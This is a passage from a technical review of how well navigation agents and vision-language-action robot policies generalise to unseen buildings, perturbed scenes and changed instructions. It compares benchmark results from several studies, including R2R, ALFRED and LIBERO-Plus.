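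To find out how local the visual learning was, they split the training buildings in two, either by area or by floor, and trained on only one part.

| Cut | Trained side | Other side of the same buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By area | 58.9% | 52.6% | 46.7% |
| By floor | 62.5% | 47.8% | 42.4% |

Success on the other side also tended to fall with distance from the training paths. When the split was by area, success was 56.3% on the group of paths nearest the training paths and 43.6% on the farthest group. An upstairs bedroom can therefore be partly unseen even if the agent has trained downstairs.

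The last experiment changed what the agent received from each image. The standard input was 2,048 numbers per view from ResNet, an image-recognition network, which carry a good deal of detail about texture and colour. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with more abstract descriptions:

| Visual input | Val-seen | Val-unseen |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities of 1,000 object labels | 47.1% | 48.2% |
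| Areas of detected objects | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Areas of 42 semantic classes, predicted | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Areas of 42 semantic classes, true labels | 55.6% | 56.2% |

They conclude that the bias lies in low-level appearance. They reason that houses and rooms have their own styles, so the same kind of object looks different in each, and an agent that learns what a particular sofa looks like can't use that knowledge elsewhere.

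The object labels are weak evidence for this remedy, because nearly all of the reduction in the gap came from a lower score in seen buildings. The predicted semantic classes are stronger evidence, because they raised the score in unseen buildings by about 6 points. A small network computed these classes from the same ResNet features, so they gave the agent no new information about the image at test time, and the improvement came from removing irrelevant detail.

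The experiment doesn't fully isolate appearance, though, because going from 2,048 numbers to 42 makes it harder to memorise anything about a building, including its layout. On Room-for-Room, a version of the task with longer paths, the gap was 23.9 points with ResNet features and still 11.7 with true semantic labels. Something other than low-level appearance must account for at least part of the remaining gap.

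Zhang and colleagues also showed that a benchmark can hide poor generalisation if it doesn't separate seen from unseen areas. The original version of Touchdown, a navigation task set in city streets, didn't separate them, and their agent scored 15.0% on its development set and 14.2% on its test set. When they divided the city by latitude, the agent scored 17.5% in the part it had trained on and 5.3% in the part it hadn't seen.

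### Adding more than a thousand buildings

The CoinRun results suggest a more direct remedy, training in many more buildings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* with a method called ScaleVLN. They used 800 scanned buildings from the HM3D collection and 491 from the Gibson collection, which together have about 7.5 times the floor area of the R2R training buildings. A program placed viewpoints and chose paths, an image model repaired defects in the rendered views, and a simple language model wrote the instructions. This produced 4.9 million pairs of instructions and paths.

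To separate the effect of more buildings from that of more examples, they varied the two independently, using the HM3D buildings:

| Added buildings | Added examples | Val-unseen success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.9% |
| 200 | 700,000 | 74.8% |
| 400 | 700,000 | 75.2% |
| 800 | 700,000 | 76.3% |
| 800 | 2,890,000 | 76.6% |

Increasing the number of buildings from 200 to 800 added 1.4 points, and quadrupling the examples in the same 800 buildings added 0.3. With 2,349 validation instructions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so the table alone is only suggestive, but it agrees with the game experiments.

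Other comparisons in the paper support the same conclusion. Keeping the HM3D data in the final stage of training raised the agent's val-unseen score from 76.6% to 79.1%, less than 1 point below its 80.0% score in seen buildings. When that stage also included extra machine-written instructions for the original 61 buildings, the val-unseen score fell to 77.1%.

Adding more buildings did not always improve results. Adding the Gibson buildings with their rendering defects left the score about the same (76.3%), while adding the repaired versions raised it to 78.1%. Paths from an earlier method, in which 29% of the connections ran through obstacles, did not improve results in unseen buildings.

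The final agent, which also used a stronger image encoder and an image-augmentation method called EnvEdit, scored 81% on val-seen, 81% on val-unseen and 80% on the test buildings. The previous best agent had scored 81%, 75% and 73%. ScaleVLN therefore closed the gap by improving performance in new buildings while matching the previous best in old ones.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The best agents now do about as well as people on R2R. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the best success rates in unseen simulated buildings at over 85%. People scored 86.4%, but they saw only what was in front of them, while most agents get the whole panorama. Smaller models can still do worse in unseen buildings than in those they trained in. One with fewer than half a billion parameters, described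 in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026), scores 81% on val-seen, 77% on val-unseen and 74% on test.

R2R is much harder in its continuous version, R2R-CE, where the agent has to walk, turn and get around furniture instead of jumping between viewpoints. An agent trained with ScaleVLN data scored only 55% on the R2R-CE test buildings. For val-unseen, *GroundingVLN* (2026) lists six trained models from 2026 with success rates from 60% to 66%. The lowest-scoring model used 1.7 million training examples and the highest-scoring about 22 million, but the models also differ in other ways. Models that rely on a colour camera and no map can score lower, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) lists two at 54% and 56%.

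The highest recent figures come from a general-purpose model with no navigation-specific training. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on 100 val-unseen episodes of R2R-CE. The model first practised in the training buildings and wrote itself notes on strategy, landmarks and when to stop. Using these notes, it succeeded in 80% of episodes within the normal step limit and 88% when allowed ten times as many steps. On RxR-CE, a similar benchmark with longer multilingual instructions, the figures were 82% and 90%.

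It is unclear how much of this is due to the notes. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested the same model without any navigation training and got 52%, but on only 50 episodes and with a different set-up. Such small samples are common. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) uses 100 episodes from 10 scenes, while the full val-unseen set for R2R-CE has 1,839 episodes. The model may also have seen the test buildings before, because Matterport3D has been public since 2017 and outsiders can't check whether its images were in the training data.

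### Choosing a model on the "unseen" buildings

All of these 2026 R2R-CE figures are for val-unseen, which researchers also use to choose which version of a model to keep. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can go wrong.

Kim and colleagues worked on ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent carries out household tasks in simulated rooms, such as putting a chilled pan on the counter. ALFRED's unseen validation and unseen test sets use different rooms from the training set and from each other. The researchers used the unseen validation set to choose the model's architecture, number of layers and training length, then submitted the best version to the test server.

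| Model | Validation, unseen rooms | Test, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| LWIT (earlier model) | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| ABP (earlier model) | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8% | 8.6% |

Their model came first on validation but finished almost 7 points behind ABP on the test. ABP did better in the test rooms than in the validation rooms, so harder test rooms alone can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues suggest that they had fitted their design choices to the visual quirks of the validation rooms, even though the model never trained in them.

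Chance probably contributed as well. Scores for the same design varied by about 3 points between training runs, more than the model's lead over ABP on validation. Picking the best of many runs increases the effect of chance. If ten equally good variants have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will on average be about 4.6 points above their true level.

Kim and colleagues propose ranking methods by their average over several variants. They also suspect that the problem is common but rarely published, because researchers who get a poor test result usually keep changing the model until it does well on the test set too. The test set may then no longer predict performance anywhere else.

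R2R shows less sign of this. The final ScaleVLN agent lost 1 point between val-unseen and test, and the small 2026 model lost 3. Even the random agent in the original paper scored 3 points lower on the test buildings, so those buildings may just be slightly harder. For R2R-CE, a val-unseen score alone is not enough to answer the question.

### From scans to real buildings

Even a test set that nobody has tuned on consists of Matterport3D buildings. Anderson and colleagues warn that most of the homes are spotless and often luxurious, that they contain few people or animals, and that the viewpoints tend to offer a commanding view that a robot might not get. Training and test buildings share these features, so a held-out scan is a new environment from the same distribution, just as a new Procgen level comes from the same generator. An agent can therefore perform as well in the test buildings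 as in the training buildings while relying on something that all the scans have in common.

The simulators also simplify movement. An R2R agent can't bump into anything, and *SC²-WM* (2026) notes that even in R2R-CE the agent may slide along obstacles.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested two navigation systems without these simplifications, on a wheeled robot in ten places it had no prior knowledge of, including laboratories, cafés, homes and a garden. Each system ran 100 episodes. JanusVLN, which uses a single forward-facing camera and outputs movements directly, succeeded in 61% of episodes in simulation and 22% in reality, and it hit something in 51% of the real episodes. CLASH, which picks waypoints from a panoramic image and uses a laser scanner and a mapping program to drive to them, succeeded in 66% of episodes in simulation and 51% in reality, with collisions in 7% of episodes.

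These drops overstate the effect of leaving the simulator, because 30 of the 100 real instructions were of harder kinds than the benchmark's, such as a request to be taken to a bed because the speaker is tired. On the other 70, which were step-by-step instructions, CLASH succeeded 44 times (63%), close to its score in simulation, while JanusVLN succeeded 15 times (21%), less than half its score in simulation. The trial can't show which component made the difference, because the two systems differ in cameras, mapping and control.

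The 3-metre rule can also overstate success. When the robot had to stop where the instruction specified, for instance outside a door and not just near it, CLASH's overall success rate fell from 51% to 37%. Neither system did noticeably better in homes than elsewhere, although homes dominate the training scans. Wang, Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign of weak generalisation even within a familiar category, but with only ten episodes per place, only a large difference would have shown up.

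GPT-6-Astra also had difficulty outside the simulator. On a real wheeled robot, without demonstrations or notes from practice, it completed 9 of 23 navigation-and-search trials.

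## Robot tests that change one factor at a time

When a robot fails in a new building, researchers can't tell from its success rate which difference caused the failure, because the walls, light, furniture and camera view all change together. So they keep the task the same, change one factor, and measure how far the success rate falls. They then change two factors at once to see whether the combination is worse than either change alone.

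### The 2023 ranking

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early study that changed one factor at a time, reported in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They were partly responding to earlier findings that left the cause unclear. For example, other researchers had reported that new kitchen counters reduced a robot's performance more than new stray objects did, but the cause could have been the counters' appearance or their height.

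Researchers built Factor World, a simulator with 19 tasks and 11 adjustable factors, and studied seven of the factors on three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, and opening a door. They left out the robot arm's starting pose because people can usually control it.

They also tested a real mobile robot that had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations. It had to pick up one of six named objects, such as a drink can, from the top of a cabinet.

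| What changed | Real-robot success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Stray objects | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 45.8% |

Each figure for a changed scene comes from 24 or 36 trials, so the standard errors are between about 5 and 10 points. The gap between the top three changes and the bottom two is clear, but the order within each group isn't. Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper for the backgrounds and the table textures, so the pattern can't explain why one change hurt performance much more than the other.

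In simulation, new backgrounds, lighting and stray objects were again easier to handle than new table textures and camera positions. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions, and new table positions were about as hard as new table textures.

The ranking partly reflects which factors varied in the training data. New backgrounds were the easiest change for the real robot but harder than lighting or stray objects in simulation. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because the real demonstrations already included many backgrounds. Those demonstrations all used one camera angle, and changing the angle hurt performance most. In simulation, the largest gap for any factor fell from about 40 points to less than 10 as the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100, with the number of demonstrations per task held constant.

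The size of the change matters too. Xie and colleagues drew camera and table positions from ranges of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 centimetres either side of the original, and the gap roughly doubled as the range widened.

Pairs of changes were usually no worse than the harder change alone. Xie and colleagues measured this as

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B)

where P_A and P_B are the success rates with one factor changed and P_AB is the rate with both changed. For 16 of the 21 pairs in simulation, the result was between −6% and +6%. On the real robot, a new table texture with a new background gave 55.6%, and a new table texture with new stray objects gave 50.0%, compared with 52.8% for the table texture alone. They concluded that researchers could study the factors separately.

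They tested two kinds of data augmentation. Random cropping, which slightly shifts the picture, helped the real robot most with new camera angles and table textures. The improvement with textures surprised them, since cropping doesn't alter texture. Random changes to brightness, colour and contrast helped with textures, as expected. The real-robot figures above are for a policy trained with both kinds, so the falls to 52.8% and 45.8% occurred despite augmentation.

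More varied demonstrations also helped. Only 35.2% of the robot's demonstrations came from the same setting as the test, and the rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge. A policy trained without those other tasks did about as well in familiar conditions but worse when anything changed. Xie and colleagues then cut the full dataset to the size of the part from the test setting, which left far fewer relevant demonstrations. The resulting policy still did about as well on most changes as the policy trained only on demonstrations from the test setting, though it was much worse with new stray objects (44.4% against 75.0%).

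### LIBERO-Plus

By 2025, VLAs were succeeding in more than 95% of trials on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark. In October 2025, Fei and colleagues tested ten publicly available models on LIBERO-Plus, which applies seven kinds of change to 40 LIBERO tasks. The table shows two of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a 7-billion-parameter VLA pretrained on Open X-Embodiment data, and π0 is a VLA pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The last column gives the mean loss across all ten models.

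| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |

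The averages give extra weight to one design, since four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it. The modest drop in performance when instructions are reworded is poor evidence that the models understand language, because tests with blank or changed instructions suggest that some of them largely ignore the instruction.

The figures for π0 are less certain than the others. Fei and colleagues reported 13.8% with the camera moved and 6.0% with a new starting pose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, reran π0 on the same final version of the benchmark with a different software implementation and got 61.0% and 40.8%. Those two changes were still the most damaging in the rerun, but π0 was far less fragile than the earlier results suggested.

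Some of the changes are large, although Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, moved it 15° to 75° around the scene, or turned it by 2° to 10°. They changed the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6° to 29°). A 30° camera move and a new tablecloth can't be measured on a common scale, so the ranking depends on the ranges they chose.

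### Why geometry hurts more than appearance

Fei and colleagues attribute the ranking to geometry. A model can ignore a new background because everything it needs is still in the same part of the picture and the recorded motion is still correct. When the camera moves, the model has to work out the same path from a different picture. A new starting pose changes the path itself and may put the arm in a position that the demonstrations don't cover, so the model can make errors from the first step. In the failures that Fei and colleagues show, moving the camera makes the arm reach for the wrong place, and changing the starting pose sends it off course.

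The layout tests support this explanation. Adding stray objects, which changes the image but usually not the correct action, reduced success only slightly for five of the models, including π0. Moving the target object, which changes both, reduced those models' success a great deal. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the target's usual location more than its identity.

One exception is sensor noise, such as blur or fog, which changes only the image but lowered the models' scores by 40 points on average. The drop ranged from about 10 points for π0-FAST, a variant of π0, to about 70 for two other models. Another exception is table texture, which was nearly as harmful as camera changes for the real robot in 2023.

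### What the wrist camera contributes

Many robot arms have a second camera on the wrist. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT that used only the fixed camera facing the scene:

| What changed | With wrist camera | Without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 92.5% |
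| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% |

On standard LIBERO, the wrist camera adds less than 2 points to the success rate, so the benchmark barely shows how much the camera matters when conditions change. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's picture with a black frame, three models using the wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. When both pictures were black, success fell almost to zero.

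In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a different model. On one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks, adding a wrist camera raised the overall success rate from 56.2% to 80.5%. The success rate in tests that moved the fixed camera rose from 11.8% to 64.9%, while the rate in tests with a new starting pose fell slightly, from 58.3% to 54.0%.

Part of this benefit comes from the test's design. LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so a model with a wrist camera keeps one familiar viewpoint. Real robots have some of the same advantage because the wrist camera moves with the gripper. An object in the middle of its picture is in roughly the same direction from the gripper in any kitchen. Mounting the wrist camera at a different angle could remove that advantage, but these tests don't cover that case.

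### Changing two things at once

To see how changes combine, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six changes, leaving out the wording of the instruction, with 2,000 trials for each condition. If two changes affect success independently, the success rate with both should be

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s_0

where s_0 is the rate with nothing changed. In these trials, the model succeeded 57.3% of the time with the camera moved and 85.8% of the time with a new background. Taking s_0 as 97.1%, the formula predicts 50.6% for both together. The actual figure was 37.7%.

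All 15 pairs did worse than the formula predicts. Fei and colleagues found the shortfall statistically significant for 12 of them, and the other three all involved lighting. Five would still be significant after a strict correction for running 15 tests. The lowest rate was 19.1%, when both the camera and the starting pose changed.

This contradicts the 2023 finding that a second change usually does no extra harm. A likely reason is the difference in training data. Each training environment in Factor World had its own mix of textures, lighting and positions, so those policies had already been trained on several factors varying together. Standard LIBERO demonstrations contain much less of this variety. The two studies also use different formulas, but that doesn't explain the contradiction, because by Xie and colleagues' measure every LIBERO-Plus pair was still between 18% and 51% worse than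 its harder change alone.

One-factor tests show what a robot trained in a narrow setting is sensitive to, but they overestimate how well it will do in a new room. If each of several changes alone lowers a model's score by 10 points, all of them together may lower it by far more than the individual results suggest.

### Training on the perturbed scenes

Fei and colleagues also tested whether training on changed scenes solves the problem. They replayed the recorded LIBERO actions in scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures, noise or stray objects, and kept the attempts that succeeded. They also reworded the instructions. They then further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on the resulting 20,000-plus episodes.

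| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background textures | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| All LIBERO-Plus tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The largest gain was for camera changes. But the camera angles in training differed from those in the test by just 5°, so this result shows only that the model can handle viewpoints close to those in its training data.

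The training set contained no new starting poses or moved target objects. Replaying a recorded motion works only if that motion is still correct, and Fei and colleagues left out pose changes because they couldn't automatically generate reliable motions for them. Changing the starting pose hurt performance most, both before and after this training. Data augmentation that alters only the picture has the same limit, because it keeps the recorded action.

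### How scores rose in 2026

*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites much higher LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 83.9% for VLANeXt, Wu and colleagues' model. How to interpret these scores depends on whether the models were trained on perturbed scenes, as Fei and colleagues' retrained model was.

Neither had. Wu and colleagues trained VLANeXt on the original LIBERO demonstrations, starting from a general vision-language model, and did no training on the perturbations. The π0.5 score comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran a publicly released LIBERO version of the model without training it further. The table compares these models with some others:

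| Model | Robot training data | Camera | Starting pose | Background | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | pooled robot data, LIBERO | 56.4% | 31.9% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | the same, plus perturbed LIBERO | 92.8% | 30.3% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| X-VLA | pooled robot data, LIBERO | 23.4% | 89.7% | 96.0% | 71.4% |
| Cosmos-Policy | LIBERO | 75.8% | 63.3% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
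| VLANeXt | LIBERO | 90.4% | 65.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | varied robot data, LIBERO | 75.4% | 77.5% | 94.6% | 85.7% |

(OpenVLA-OFT's scores differ slightly from those given earlier because the final benchmark leaves out tasks that most of the early models could solve.)

The retrained OpenVLA-OFT shows that training on one kind of change makes a model more robust to that kind. π0.5 and VLANeXt are evidence that a model can become more robust without such training. Zhang and colleagues credit π0.5's robustness to its varied training data, which includes data from mobile robots, tabletop robots in many environments, and the web. VLANeXt had no such robot data, so its score suggests that the model's design helps, including the wrist camera and the way it uses the arm's joint positions. Cosmos-Policy builds on a model trained to predict internet video, which may be a third way to improve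 robustness. None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, because the models differ in many ways.

Wu and colleagues may have fitted VLANeXt's design to LIBERO-Plus, even though the model never trained on it, because they ran more than 500 experiments and chose design features partly by their scores on that benchmark. The ALFRED researchers had the same problem when they tuned their model on "unseen" validation rooms. Wu and colleagues made most of their choices on Spatial, one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. VLANeXt beats OpenVLA-OFT by 9 points on Spatial and by 13 to 20 points on the other three groups. This is some evidence that the design isn't specific to the Spatial tasks, but all four groups have the same seven kinds of change, so the design may still be specific to those.

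Wu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group, whereas Higham and colleagues tested versions trained on all four groups together. Higham and colleagues' results average about 86% for π0.5 across the groups and changes, close to the cited score, but only about 77% for VLANeXt.

Robustness on LIBERO-Plus doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues applied the same seven kinds of change to RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. After training on the benchmark's standard demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 78.4% of unchanged trials but 27.6% of trials with a new starting pose. On LIBERO-Plus, it had succeeded in 77.5% of trials with a new starting pose. LingBot-VA, a video-based model, succeeded in more than 80% of trials with new lighting, backgrounds, noise, layouts or wording, but 28.9% with the camera moved and 36.2% with a new starting pose.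 Changes in geometry were still the main difficulty for both models.

### Successful trials can get worse too

A success rate counts a trial as a success even if the robot nearly failed. Higham and colleagues give an example in which π0.5 has to move a bowl to a plate while the camera is in a new position. The arm drops the bowl, picks it up again and finishes the task.

They compared successful trials on standard LIBERO with successful trials on LIBERO-Plus, measuring how long each took, how much the gripper opened and closed, how far the arm travelled, and how jerky the motion was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk can wear out the arm. On the Spatial tasks with the camera moved, π0.5 and VLANeXt had almost the same success rate but behaved quite differently:

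| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the camera moved | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in average jerk of the gripper's path | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in gripper opening and closing | +37.8% | +2.5% |

Across all models, task groups and kinds of change, when the success rate fell further, the trials that still succeeded tended to be slower and jerkier. The correlations were only moderate (0.52 for duration and 0.43 for average jerk of the gripper's path), and the distance the gripper travelled was almost unrelated to the drop in success. Moving the camera also made successful trials less consistent in duration, jerk and gripper movement for every model and task group tested.

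An arm that starts in an unusual pose may need a longer path, so a slower trial after a pose change isn't necessarily a worse one. Moving the camera doesn't change the best path, so the extra time and repeated gripping in those trials come from the model rather than the task.

The comparison probably understates the decline because it leaves out failed trials. If the arm drops the bowl and can't pick it up again, the trial counts as a failure and doesn't affect the averages for successful trials. In several cases, some changes, such as new lighting, made successful trials more alike. Higham and colleagues suggest that the arm may have stopped recovering from bad grasps, so mostly clean runs remained among the successes.

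## Tests of whether a robot follows its instructions or repeats a memorised movement

A robot that reliably puts a mug on a shelf may have memorised a movement from the demonstrations and repeat it whenever the scene looks familiar. Or it may have learned a transferable skill, which is to take the target from the instruction, find that object in the image, and reach for it wherever it is. Both produce the same behaviour in the training kitchen, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change something that would make a robot with the skill act differently from one repeating a movement.

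| Change | With a memorised movement, the arm | With a transferable skill, the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved | reaches for the old place | reaches for the new place |
| Instruction names another object in view | goes for the usual object | goes for the named object |
| Target removed | reaches for the old place | doesn't grasp |
| Target swapped for something else | grasps the substitute | doesn't grasp |
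| Instruction blank or meaningless | makes the usual movement | has no clear right action |

The top two tests are the most informative because each has a correct action that the robot can probably perform. The others are weaker evidence because demonstrations normally show a robot completing its task, so a policy that grasps well may never have been trained on an example of holding still. When the mug is missing, it might reach for the usual place only because it has not learned what else to do.

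Both explanations can also be partly right. A policy might track the mug accurately but ignore the instruction, or use the instruction to choose among several memorised movements.

### Why a high LIBERO score fits both explanations

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that each LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, background and success criterion as the matching training task. The only difference is a small change in the objects' starting positions. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that LIBERO places objects within regions 2 to 5 centimetres wide. If the gripper opens wider than the object, it can tolerate some of this variation, so a nearly fixed movement will often succeed.

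A model can therefore score above 90% on LIBERO without having learned to look for anything. Fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) on LIBERO's demonstrations also encourages memorising, because a memorised movement fits them about as well as a skill does.

### Removing, replacing and moving the target

Zhou and colleagues changed LIBERO tasks to test whether a robot had memorised a movement. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still made its grasping movement where the bottle usually stood. The paper illustrates these cases but gives no success rates for them, so they are weaker evidence.

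They also tried a task with two steps. The model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when one instruction included both. This is evidence that the model couldn't chain what it had learned, but it reveals little about how the model performs each step. A robot with two good skills might also fail here, because the second step starts from a situation that its demonstrations don't cover.

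The displacement test is more informative. Zhou and colleagues moved the target gradually further from its usual place and measured the success rates of π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, the model on which OpenVLA-OFT is based. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units on the test's scale. π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units, after which its success rate also fell to zero. When the models failed, the arm tended to go to the target's usual place.

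In the main benchmark, which rearranges objects more generally, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero when object positions changed. π0.5's best result was 38%, on the Goal group of tasks. A policy that only replayed fixed paths would struggle to reach 38%, so π0.5 must be using the objects' actual positions to some extent.

### Removing or changing the instruction

In the one-factor tests, rewording the instruction reduced success relatively little. Fei and colleagues considered three possible reasons: the models might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or largely ignore the instruction. Keyword matching seemed unlikely, because OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well even when the rewording replaced the keywords.

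Rewording the instruction does not affect a policy that never uses it, so to detect such a policy, researchers need to remove the instruction or change it to one that requires a different action.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Object tasks, in which the robot puts a named item in a basket. With a blank instruction, it did about as well as with the original one. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The second result is stronger evidence that the robot was repeating a memorised movement, because the tomato sauce was there and the instruction named it.

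Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran the blank-instruction test on more models. Each cell gives the success rate with the correct instruction and then with a blank one:

| Model | Object tasks | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 91% → 55% | 93% → 6% |
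| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 97% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | – | – |

All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed in about 10% of trials. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and π0.5 all scored close to 10%. With the correct instruction they scored above 90%, so these models use language when the scene doesn't show which task to perform. In the Object tasks, the scene often reveals the task, so some models can succeed without the instruction.

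Fei and colleagues reported a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO's Long tasks, which conflicts with the 12% in the table. The lower figure is easier to believe, because the robot can't determine from a shared scene alone which of ten tasks to do.

Some models also ignore instructions that contradict the scene. When Grant and colleagues replaced the target's name with another object's, X-VLA still completed the original Object tasks in 60% to 90% of trials. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the network's internal activity with more than 99% accuracy, so the information does reach the network.

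*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) similarly found that VLAs kept high LIBERO scores with images alone, and that their grasps still clustered mainly around the object from the training task when given no instruction.

SmolVLA is an exception, failing all 500 Object trials when the instruction was blank. This may show that it depends on language, but a blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input and may have disrupted the model for that reason alone.

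Zhou and colleagues describe the effect of rewording inconsistently. They say the models are severely sensitive to small changes in wording, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the models' apparent stability under such changes to overfitting. One of their examples fits the second description, since the arm picked up the salad dressing as usual when given the meaningless instruction "xxx".

### Scoring the grasp and the choice separately

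A robot can fail to pick up a mug because it chose the wrong object or because it fumbled the right one, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Emukpere and colleagues therefore used three scores. "Success" means the arm is holding the named object at the end of the trial. "Grasped anything" means the arm picked up any object during the trial. "Ended near target" means the gripper finished within 5 centimetres of the named object.

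Emukpere and colleagues trained and tested models to grasp one of five objects on a simulated table: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker pen. They used increasingly random layouts. Each object had its own region of the table in the first three layouts, but could be anywhere in the last. Each row of results comes from 100 trials.

| Model | Area in which an object could appear | Success | Grasped anything | Ended near target |
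|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | whole table (35 × 50 cm) | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | whole table (35 × 50 cm) | 6% | 15% | 16% |

SmolVLA did about as well in the smallest regions, which resemble LIBERO's, as it does on LIBERO. It hardly ever got near the right object when objects could be anywhere on the table.

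Even so, the results for the middle layouts don't fit a single fixed path per object. If the arm always went to the centre of the object's region, and objects were spread evenly over that 12 × 16 centimetre region, the gripper would finish within 5 centimetres of the target in about 41% of trials. SmolVLA did so in all 100, so it was adjusting to what it saw, though often not accurately enough to grasp the object.

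Emukpere and colleagues then tested new combinations of familiar objects and places. Each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during testing. SmolVLA's training data therefore included every object and demonstrations of reaching into every region.

| Object and region | Success | Grasped anything | Ended near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
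| New combination | 0% | 31% | 2% |

SmolVLA could identify which of the three places where it had been trained to pick up the mug held it, so it was using the image. It could also reach the other two places, because it had learned to pick up other objects there, but it almost never went to the mug when the mug was in one of them. SmolVLA seems to have learned which places go with which object, and to have used the image and the instruction only to choose among those places. This is the clearest evidence in these studies against a transferable skill, because the new combinations of object and place required no unfamiliar movement.

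The models seem to get worse at grasping as well as at choosing the right object, although Emukpere and colleagues conclude that they keep their grasping skill. In their tests, SmolVLA's rate of grasping any object fell from 98% to 12% as the layouts became more random. Finding an object was difficult even when there was no choice to make: with a single object placed anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of trials. Adding a second object cut that to 2%, so choosing the right one was difficult too.

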